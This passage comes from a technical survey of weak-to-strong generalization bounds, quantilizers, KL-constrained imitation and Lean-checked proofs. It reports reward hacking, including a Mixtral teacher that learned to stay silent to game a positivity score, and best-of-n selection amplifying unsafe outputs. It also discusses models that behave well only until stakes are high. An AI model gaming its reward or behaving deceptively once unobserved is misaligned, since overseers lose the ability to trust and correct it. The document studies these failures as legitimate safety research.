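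The theorem's guarantee holds only if the engineer minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from ordinary training. The direction matters because the KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 50% and the student gives it 99%. Ordinary training penalises this by 1.61 and the reversed version by only 0.64. If the supervisor is at 99% and the student at 50%, the penalties swap. Reversed training thus penalises the student less for being confident where the supervisor is unsure.

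Convexity is also a problem for classifiers, because the average of two standard classifiers is usually not a classifier of the same type. Mulgund and Pabbaraju let the student average the outputs of k classifiers that share the same fixed features. This adds an error that vanishes as k grows. In their experiments, the gain followed the misfit well with k around 100.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both convexity and realizability. For squared error, their bound is

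student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + 2ab,

where every error is an average over many training runs. Here a is the square root of the student's error. To understand b, imagine repeating the whole process with new training data and keeping only the runs that end with the same student. Then b is the typical distance between that student and the average of the supervisors in those runs.

With a misfit of 16 and a = 3, as in the kitchen example, the guaranteed gain is 13 if b is 0.5. If b is 3, the last term is 18, which exceeds the misfit, so the theorem guarantees no gain. The theorem applies much more widely but is harder to use, because an engineer cannot calculate a without correct answers. It also covers only the average run, not the particular student the engineer has trained. Xu and colleagues identify one case, a form of linear regression, in which making the student larger shrinks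 the last term to zero while the misfit stays positive. They also found that combining ordinary and reversed training consistently improved students in practice.

### Errors that the student cannot copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study labels that are either right or wrong. Their main example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. It would mislabel a review that calls a film "an incredible waste of two hours".

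Someone could also have written "a horrible waste of two hours", which means much the same and gets the correct label. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't fit both labels, so if it copies the rule's mistake, it gets the correctly labelled paraphrase wrong, which lowers its training accuracy. But a student that only weighs individual words can reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

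The theorem measures how closely the two groups of reviews are connected with a number c, called the expansion. Take a large enough set of correctly labelled reviews, of a kind that depends on which students are possible. The share of mislabelled reviews with a paraphrase in this set must be more than c times the set's own share of the correctly labelled ones. If c is 0.85 and the set holds half of the correctly labelled reviews, it must contain paraphrases of more than 42% of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always treats paraphrases alike,

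student error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2),

where α is the supervisor's error rate. The student is therefore sure to beat the supervisor if they disagree on less than 1.5cα of the examples. A student that often changes its answer between paraphrases gets a weaker bound.

This bound rises with disagreement between the student and the supervisor, whereas the bound proved by Charikar and colleagues falls with misfit. The student can improve on the supervisor only by disagreeing where the supervisor is wrong. In the misfit theorem, realizability and convexity ensure that disagreement helps on balance, but here the student could also disagree with correct labels.

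Lang and colleagues tested the theory on reviews from the film website IMDb. They trained a simple classifier on the features of a pretrained language model and calculated the bound with a slightly tighter formula:

| Correct label | Rule's error | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

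The bound correctly predicted that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews. For positive reviews, the expansion was only about 0.5, so the bound allowed the student to be worse than the rule, and the student did turn out worse. The student also learned to classify reviews that the rule could not label, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

These calculations used correct labels to estimate the expansion. Finding the set of reviews with the lowest expansion is also computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues approximated it by training many students. The results are good evidence for their explanation, but an engineer without correct labels could not have calculated the bounds.

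### A limit on the improvement

The misfit theorems give a minimum gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) also gives a maximum gain in a simple model, where supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. Training changes only the top layer, and the student is stronger only because it has more units. If the supervisor's squared error is a fraction L of the target's total squared size, the student's error is at least ¾L² of that size.

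A short argument shows why the square appears. Suppose the correct function is scaled to length 1. The supervisor is as accurate as its features allow, so its labels are at right angles to its remaining error and have length √(1 − L). The student starts from zero and gradually learns the components of these labels, so its output is never longer than the labels. Its distance from the correct function is therefore at least 1 − √(1 − L), which is at least L/2, so its squared error is at least L²/4. A more careful argument raises the constant from ¼ to ¾.

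If the supervisor's error is 1%, the student's error can't fall below 0.0075%, a 133-fold improvement. The largest possible improvement is about 13-fold when the supervisor's error is 10%, and less than threefold when it is 50%, so the limit is most restrictive when the supervisor is poor. Training a chain of students, each on the labels of the one before, doesn't avoid the limit, because no student in the chain can lengthen the labels it receives.

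The limit doesn't apply to a student whose top layer already contains something about the task, because that student has another source of information. This matters for the language-model experiments, where the students had learned a great deal before they saw any weak labels.

Medvedev and colleagues had shown that linear networks can reach the quadratic rate. In October 2026, Oliveira and Paquette's *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* showed that networks with the widely used ReLU activation can too. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a single wave-like pattern whose degree k measures its complexity. If α > k, a supervisor with d^α units has an error of order d^−(α−k), and the student's error is of the order of the square of the supervisor's. With d = 100, k = 2 and a million units, the supervisor's error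 is around 1% and the student's around 0.01%, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which simulations closely support.

The student reaches this rate only if training stops at the right time. Its error starts at 100% and, if training never stops, ends up equal to the supervisor's. If the target combines several patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the best improvement can be less than quadratic.

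The limit also depends on measuring squared error. A classification is correct if the output falls on the right side of a threshold, even if the output is far from its numerical target. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a simple classification problem in which the supervisor's labels are barely better than random guesses. Under some conditions the student still generalises successfully, and under others it guesses at random.

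### Competing explanations

The proofs give several explanations of how a student filters out its supervisor's errors, and each comes from a different setting.

Charikar and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to better features from pretraining. They compare the student to a person who finds Italian easier to learn because they already speak several languages. The supervisor's mistakes don't fit these features well, so the student doesn't reproduce all of the mistakes. When data were scarce, a less expressive model learned better features and was the better student, so a larger model is not always the stronger one in this sense.

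Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, attribute the gain to capacity, meaning the range of functions a model can represent. Their supervisor is a linear image classifier and their student is a small nonlinear network. Some images contain an easy clue, such as a dog's face, some contain a hard one, such as its tail, and some contain both. The supervisor can learn only the easy clue, so it guesses at random when only the tail is visible. But it correctly labels most images that contain both clues, and the student can learn from these that the tail also indicates a dog.

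In this setting, a student with few examples fits all the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. It still generalises well unless it has too few examples. With plenty of examples, the student can reach almost zero error while still disagreeing with some labels. Oh and colleagues found that training it further, until it fitted every label, raised its error back to around the supervisor's. Early stopping therefore explains part of the gain here, as it does for the random networks of Medvedev and colleagues. The language-model students whose accuracy rose and then fell during training followed a similar pattern.

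*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting noise. A supervisor whose penalty is too weak learns the noise in its training data, and a student with a stronger penalty can smooth some of it out. In one case covered by the paper's formulas, the supervisor's error does not fall as the size of its training set, n, grows, while the student's falls in proportion to n^(−2/3). A thousand times more data would make the student's error 100 times smaller.

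If the supervisor has the best possible penalty and size, the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's. A large gain over the supervisor may therefore reflect only the supervisor's poor training.

Even without these advantages, a student can improve on its supervisor. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give the supervisor and student the same capacity and training rule, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student is trained on a limited number of the supervisor's labels, so it cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly. It can beat the supervisor when it has enough labels to learn from but not so many that it inherits the supervisor's noise. Depending on the noise and the structure of the data, the range of label counts that helps can be a single interval or two separate ones.

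These explanations can lead to opposite advice about how many labels to use. In Oh and colleagues' setting, more labels make the gain possible when examples are scarce, but in Zeinalpour and Najafi's setting they can destroy it. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage. An engineer with correct answers could try several amounts of labels and keep the best student, but an engineer without them would have to know which explanation applies.

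### What unlabelled data cannot show

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a small example in which nobody can tell from unlabelled data whether the student improved. In it, u, z and v are independent variables, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor's answer is 2u + z + v. The student can represent only u and z, so it learns 2u + z. Their answers differ by v, whose average square is 1, so the misfit is 1 whatever the true answer is.

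The table shows their two possible truths below a simpler one that meets the conditions of Charikar and colleagues:

| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1 |
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

For example, if the correct answer is u/2 + v, the supervisor's error is 1.5u + z, whose mean square is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. The student makes the same error and also omits v, which adds 1 and brings its mean square to 4.25.

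The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are identical in all three cases, so an engineer cannot tell which row is true, however many unlabelled examples they collect. The same problem arises when different rewards fit the same behaviour. Li and Cai prove that any method for deciding between their two cases without correct answers must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

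In the kitchen, v could record whether the glasses are hand-wash only, which the robot's camera cannot detect. Ignoring v loses useful knowledge if the owner responds to it correctly, but removes an error if the owner has the rule backwards. The misfit measures how much the robot left out, regardless of whether leaving it out helped.

For a student like this one, the exact relationship is

gain = misfit − 2⟨f, g − s⟩,

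where f is the correct answer and g − s is what the student left out of the supervisor's answer. If the student can represent the correct answer, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Otherwise, the engineer may still know that the part of the correct answer beyond the student's reach has length at most ρ. The gain then lies within 2ρ√misfit of the misfit. In the example, ρ is 1, so the gain can be anywhere from −1 to 3. If the engineer knew that ρ was below 0.5, the gain would have to be positive, and no correct answers would be necessary.

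Adding another supervisor doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai add one that answers −2u + z − v. If the truth is u/2 + v, the best training labels give the original supervisor a weight of 5/8 and the new one 3/8. If the truth is −(u/2 + v), these weights are reversed. An engineer who can't tell which case holds can do no better than equal weights, which add 0.25 to the squared error in both cases. Comparing the supervisors shows where their errors differ, but it doesn't reveal the errors they share.

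### Anchor labels

Li and Cai's remedy is to collect a small number of answers known to be correct, which they call anchors. The engineer needs only enough anchors to estimate ⟨f, g − s⟩, not enough to train the student. For each anchor, the engineer multiplies the correct answer by the difference between the supervisor's answer and the student's. Subtracting twice the average of these products from the misfit gives an estimate of the gain.

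In the example, one anchor is enough to distinguish u/2 + v from −(u/2 + v), because the product is always positive in one case and always negative in the other. Real tasks have noisier products and smaller gains. If the products have a noise scale of 1 and the true gain is 0.2, Li and Cai's general formula requires about 740 anchors to get the sign right with 95% probability. A gain of 0.1 requires four times as many.

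With 100 supervisors instead of one, the formula requires about 1,660 anchors for a gain of 0.2, and these also cover every weighted average of the supervisors. The number of anchors grows slowly with the number of supervisors because the engineer can use the same anchors for all of them. It may not need to grow at all if the student leaves out the same thing with each supervisor. In a simulation of this case, 100 to 110 anchors were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors. When the omissions were unrelated, the number of anchors needed rose from 175 to 749.

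For choosing the best weights, as opposed to checking whether the student beats its supervisor, the expected excess error is at most v₀²·d/n, where n is the number of anchors and v₀² is an upper bound on the average square of the correct answers. Here d measures how many independent ways the candidate students differ, and is always smaller than the number of supervisors. With nine supervisors and v₀² = 1, d is at most 8, so 800 anchors keep the expected excess within 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the student. If the engineer knows exactly how the supervisors were trained, this can settle some of the differences and reduce d.

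Randomly chosen anchors can miss rare situations. If the student fails on one load in a thousand, a random set of 100 anchors will include none of those loads about 90% of the time. The estimate of the average gain could still be accurate, but the household would learn nothing about the rare failure.

The anchors must also be correct on average. If the owner supplies them and overlooks wear on the glaze, the estimate will show only how well the student matches the owner's opinion. A laboratory could provide real anchors by measuring the wear on a few hundred racks. This is much cheaper than testing every rack the robot might produce, but it requires information that neither the owner nor the robot had.

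With enough anchors, the engineer could train the student on them alone. Li and Cai find that weak supervisors are worthwhile when anchors are few relative to the complexity of the task and the best weighted average of the supervisors captures most of the correct answer.

### Better than which comparator?

A student can beat its own supervisor and still do worse than another supervisor, or worse than it would have done if trained on correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is −(u/2 + v). The student's error is 8.25, compared with 11.25 for its supervisor, but the other supervisor's error is only 3.25. The same student trained on correct answers would learn −u/2 and have an error of 1. Li and Cai point out that a student may beat the labels it learned from, beat the best single supervisor or match a fully supervised student, and that none of these results implies another.

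Most of the theorems concern only the student's own supervisor:

| Work | Comparator | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Own supervisor | Convex classes, such as a last layer on fixed features |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju | Own supervisor | Convex classes, or averages of classifiers on fixed features |
| Xu and colleagues | Own supervisor, averaged over training runs | Very general, but with a term that depends on the truth |
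| Lang and colleagues | Correct labels | Classifiers that treat most paraphrases alike |
| Medvedev and colleagues | Own supervisor | Two-layer networks with a random first layer |
| Oliveira and Paquette | Own supervisor | Two-layer networks with a random first layer |
| Wu and Sahai | Correct labels | Linear classifiers on Gaussian data |
| Oh and colleagues | Correct labels | A small two-layer image network |
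| Wu and colleagues | Own supervisor and the best-tuned supervisor | Regularised regression on random features |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Own supervisor | Linear regression, including on random features |
| Li and Cai | Own supervisor, the best weighting and the fully supervised student | Students whose training is linear in the labels |

The most precise results come from linear models and small networks. Li and Cai's analysis covers a language model if the engineer trains only a linear layer on top of it, but it covers training the whole model only through a linear approximation. The bounds from Xu et al. and Lang et al. can apply when the engineer trains the whole model, but calculating them requires correct answers.

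## Limits on harm measured against human behaviour

The guarantees so far concern how well a learner performs. Some researchers instead try to limit the harm it can do by keeping its behaviour close to that of people, who almost never do certain catastrophic things. A robot that acts enough like its owner will almost never flood the kitchen, even if nobody has told it that floods are bad. But a robot can only outperform its owner by acting differently, and the limit on harm weakens as the differences grow.

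### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximiser.

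Suppose the person takes action a with probability p(a). The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer takes each action in it with probability p(a)/q and never takes the others. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm of quantilizer ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of person.

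If an owner floods the kitchen on one evening in a million and q is 0.01, the robot floods it on at most one evening in 10,000. The robot reaches this limit only if every action that causes a flood scores in the top 1%. If floods are unrelated to the score, their probability stays at one in a million. The limit holds for every kind of harm, however badly the engineer chose the score.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score. If no action may be more than 1/q times as likely as it is under human behaviour, the best strategy is to raise the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to that limit until they add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

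MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a flood requires 20 particular placements in a row, and the owner makes each of them half the time, so the owner causes a flood about once in a million evenings. If the robot picks every placement from the better half of the owner's options, and the dangerous ones happen to score highest, it causes a flood every evening. Each choice doubles the probability of a dangerous placement, and 20 doublings make a flood about a million times more likely. The robot can avoid this by generating plans for the whole evening and picking from the better half of those, which at most doubles the probability of a flood.

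### The best of n samples

An easy way to approximate a quantilizer is best-of-n sampling from a model of human behaviour. The result can be harmful only if at least one of the n samples is. The chance of that is at most the sum of the samples' individual chances, which is known as the union bound:

P(chosen action is harmful) ≤ P(at least one sample is harmful) ≤ n·p.

With n = 100 and p = one in a million, the limit is one in 10,000, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. On average, the quantilizer's choice is at the 99.5th percentile of human actions, slightly above the 99th percentile for the best of 100.

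The actual risk can come close to this limit. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that filter out samples that look unsafe and return the highest-scoring one left. If some unsafe samples get through the filter and outscore all the safe ones, the chance of returning one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of samples and p is the chance that any given sample is unsafe and gets through. When p is 1%, this is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in robots that choose among up to 75 candidate actions. As the number of candidates grew, a selection rule that never picked an action it predicted to be unsafe picked more of the unsafe actions it had missed.

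The probability p refers to whatever the robot samples from, which in practice is a learned model of people. Suppose behaviour cloning produces a robot that departs from its owner's behaviour in one run in a hundred. Behaviour cloning's guarantee allows all of those runs to flood the kitchen. A robot that picks the best of 100 samples could then flood the kitchen on 63% of evenings, even though the owner almost never does.

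### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

Developers use the KL divergence to keep language models close to their starting point. It is the logarithm of how many times as likely each output has become, averaged over the system's own outputs, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes every action it might take 100 times as likely, so its divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A budget of 5 nats allows far more harm than this quantilizer does, even though the two divergences are close.

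To see why, consider only whether the kitchen floods. Let p be the owner's probability of a flood and P the robot's. Ignoring all other details can't increase the divergence, so a budget of K nats requires

P·ln(P/p) + (1 − P)·ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The terms that involve only P add up to at least −ln 2, or about −0.69, and the term with 1 − p is never negative. That leaves

P ≤ (K + 0.69) / ln(1/p).

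With K = 5 and p = one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so P can be as high as 5.69/13.8, or about 0.41. The robot reaches this value if it floods the kitchen on 41% of evenings and acts exactly like the owner on the rest. The logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.41/0.000001), or about 12.9, on flood evenings and ln 0.59, or about −0.5, on the others, so its average over all evenings is 5, the value of K.

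A quantilizer limits the ratio for every action separately, whereas a KL budget limits only the average of the ratios' logarithms. Making a flood 410,000 times as likely adds a logarithm of only 12.9 nats to that average, and the ordinary evenings bring the average down. If the engineer instead limited every logarithm to 5, no action could become more than e⁵, or 148, times as likely, and the chance of a flood would be at most 0.015%. A KL budget of 5 nats would keep floods below 1% only if the owner's own probability of a flood were about 10⁻²²⁰ or less.

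Best-of-n sampling shows how much information the average loses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives its KL divergence as at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. The exact value can be much lower, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) points out. Wachi and colleagues use the stricter chi-squared divergence, and prove that the chance of an event can rise by at most √(χ²·p(1 − p)), where χ² is this divergence. The table shows what an engineer could conclude about a one-in-a-million event from each measure alone:

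| Measure | Value for the best of 100 | Highest possible chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 0.7% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 31% |

Developers usually set the weight of the penalty, λ, rather than a budget. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that this leads to the exponential reweighting described earlier, with a factor of e^(r/λ) for an output with reward r. A small change in λ can therefore turn a negligible risk into the most likely outcome. Suppose the one-in-a-million flood mistakenly earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The flood then happens 0.015% of the time with λ = 0.2, about 2% with λ = 0.1, and 62% with λ = 0.07.

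### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

If a learned model gives too much probability to things people never do, these limits are measured against an inaccurate picture of human behaviour. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator what to do.

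The learner keeps a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

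Suppose three models of the owner remain when the robot picks up a bowl:

| Place for the bowl | Model A | Model B | Model C | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rack | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Upper rack | 30% | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Blocking the spray arm | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The robot asks the owner the remaining 20% of the time. It never blocks the spray arm on its own, because two of the models rule that out.

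If the true model is among those the learner keeps, the learner never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. Asking the demonstrator adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability of that action, where θ is the chance of asking. Each action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator, and these factors multiply over a run. If the learner has a 1% chance of asking at each of 100 steps, a particular harmful run is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely as under the demonstrator.

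The general theorem is much weaker, because a harmful run might be one in which the robot asks unusually often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can limit only the expected total of θ³ over the learner's lifetime, which is at most

|A|·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the true model's starting weight. With four actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this is about 10¹⁶, so the robot could ask at every step for longer than any household will exist. Putting the same numbers into their bound on harm for a 100-step run gives a limit below 100% only if the owner's own probability is below about 10 to the power of minus two million. The theorem does establish that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely. If the owner would never do something at all, the robot won't do it either, provided the true model stays in the set.

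In a small simulation, the learner did much better than the formula guarantees. It imitated a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, while the formula would allow about 2 × 10⁵⁰ requests if every model started with the same weight. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

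The theorem assumes that the true model is one of the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic, and that the environment responds in the same way whether the learner or the demonstrator chose an action. The engineer also has to choose α. The probability that the true model ever drops out of the set is at most α/w. With the numbers above, this bound is 1%, far larger than the one-in-a-million risk the engineer wants to control. A smaller α lowers the bound but makes the robot ask more often. The theorem doesn't require the environment to reset after mistakes, or any limit on how bad an outcome can be. The performance guarantees for behaviour cloning, by contrast, weaken as the harm from a flood grows.

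### Staying close to an ordinary imitator

An approach that takes less computation is to train an ordinary imitator, then apply reinforcement learning with a limit on the KL divergence from that imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the resulting system may be less safe than the people it imitates.

One reason is the direction of the divergence. Ordinary training ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to what people do, but the imitator can also give some probability to things they never do. Suppose an owner never puts a knife under the spray arm, but the imitator does so 1% of the time. The divergence from owner to imitator is only 0.01 nats. A robot that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the owner.

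The problem gets worse in new situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which keeps every computable explanation that fits the data and halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. One such explanation is that the owner behaves normally until the first power cut and from then on does whatever maximises the robot's reward. If there has never been a power cut, this explanation has predicted the owner's behaviour just as well as the true one. If it takes 30 more bits to describe than the true explanation, the imitator gives it about a billionth of the weight.

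A robot can exploit that small weight by switching to maximising its reward after the power cut, for a total penalty of roughly 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it then runs. More recordings don't help much, because they rule out the explanation only if they include a power cut, and other simple events will still be new. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

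Another test of the idea used Mixtral, an openly available language model. The learner played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies were. Its KL divergence from the original model over a whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats in one version and 20 in another. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, which the scoring program rated as neutral. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. With the 10-nat limit, the teacher was silent less consistently.

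A budget of 10 nats can make a model certain to do something the original model does in only one of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to a student. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as common or more common, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token. An automated judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

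This is good evidence that a moderate KL budget can permit behaviour that people rarely show. It only partly tests the theory, because a silent teacher isn't catastrophic and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its being optimal.

Their remedy is to measure the divergence from the cautious learner that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. If its set of models includes the true one, that learner never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any system within K nats of the learner is also within K nats of the demonstrator. This rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. KL limits are still weak against events that are merely rare, and under a 5-nat limit the probability of a one-in-a-million flood could still rise to 41%. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the system would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

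### Objections

Paul Christiano argued, in a discussion of Cohen's 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that the cautious learner might have to ask far too often. Suppose there are N candidate models and N decisions, and only one model is correct. Each wrong model behaves perfectly except when its mistake would do the most damage, and on every decision at least one model disagrees with the rest. The learner can't tell which disagreements matter, so it has to ask all N times. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought w could be less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a realistic model of a person.

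Cohen agreed with the calculation but thought the example unrealistic, because most wrong models would make obvious mistakes early and be eliminated after a few observations. For simple cases, Vanessa Kosoy then sketched an algorithm that needs around log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. Here ε is the total starting weight of the dangerous models and δ is the lowest starting weight the true one could have. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.0001, that is fewer than 20 questions, ignoring constants. Christiano accepted this for people who always act the same way in the same situation, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much weight a learner would give to models that behave well only until the stakes are high, which nobody has measured.

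In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) address six arguments that an advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction, and conclude that it probably would not. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant raised a more practical objection to quantilizers, saying that how to train one is an open problem. Sampling works when q is 0.01, but if q is one in a billion, the system has to generate around a billion plans to find one in the top fraction q.

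Other commenters object that imitation gives up too much capability. If another method produces systems far better than people, developers will have a strong incentive to use it instead. One reply is that many imitators working together could solve problems that no single person could. But their errors can add up, so the limits on harm get weaker as the group grows. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept that their proposal could hold back superhuman systems, and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman".

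### What better performance costs

A quantilizer makes this trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose the owner's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, and the score is accurate except that it ignores floods. The owner causes a flood on one evening in a million, and each flood costs as much as 100,000 dirty dishes. The last column subtracts the largest possible flood losses from the robot's average score:

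| q | Average score | Highest chance of a flood | Guaranteed average after floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 74 | 1 in 100,000 | 73 |
| 0.01 | 81 | 1 in 10,000 | 71 |
| 0.001 | 87 | 1 in 1,000 | −13 |

Each tenfold reduction in q multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds fewer points than the previous reduction. Of these four settings, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee. To match the caterer's score of 98, the robot would need a q of about one in 370,000, and floods could then happen on 37% of evenings. The robot cannot choose an arrangement that the owner would never try, whatever the value of q.

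These figures also depend on knowing how often people cause harm. To be 95% confident that floods happen on fewer than one evening in a million, an engineer would need records of about three million evenings without a flood. For very rare disasters, the engineer therefore has to rely on judgement or on other evidence about how they happen.

For harms that people cause often, these limits are too high to matter. If the owner's usual arrangement wears away the glaze on 30% of evenings, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a limit of 300%, which rules out nothing. Even a perfect imitator would damage the glaze as often as the owner does. Wachi and colleagues similarly point out that staying close to the original distribution limits how much their filter's selection can amplify unsafe outputs but doesn't remove the ones already there. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore trust the demonstrator only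 to avoid the particular outcomes they want to prevent. An owner who has never noticed the wear can't be trusted to avoid it, and neither can a robot whose only safeguard is that it behaves like the owner.

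## Standards that do not depend on the demonstrator's skill

Judging a learner that outperforms its demonstrator requires a standard that doesn't depend on what the demonstrator can do or see. For some tasks, a computer can check the result, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid or a program passes its tests. For others, engineers can try to make a human judge with limited ability more reliable by having AI systems debate in front of the judge.

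### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a fairly small program, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms. This guarantee is the same for a student's exercise as for a theorem that no person could have proved, and it is not defined by a margin relative to a demonstrator's performance.

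On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

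A proof can go well beyond what a human comparator has achieved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 operations. Decades of human work had lowered the bound from 3 to about 2.37, so any bound up to about 2.37 would have satisfied a guarantee relative to mathematicians.

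A checker can confirm that an attempt succeeded, but an engineer can't use it to find out how much better a failed attempt could have been. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. For most of the problems without a result, nobody knows whether the model missed a proof that exists.

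OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after publishing them. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal proof containing the error. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The withdrawals don't show how many errors remain in the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, because they cover only errors found within a day.

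### Whether the statement is the intended one

Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the statement as typed. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would soon notice that mistake, because the kernel should reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone types a condition that no number can meet, such as being both above 5 and below 3, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about the numbers that meet it.

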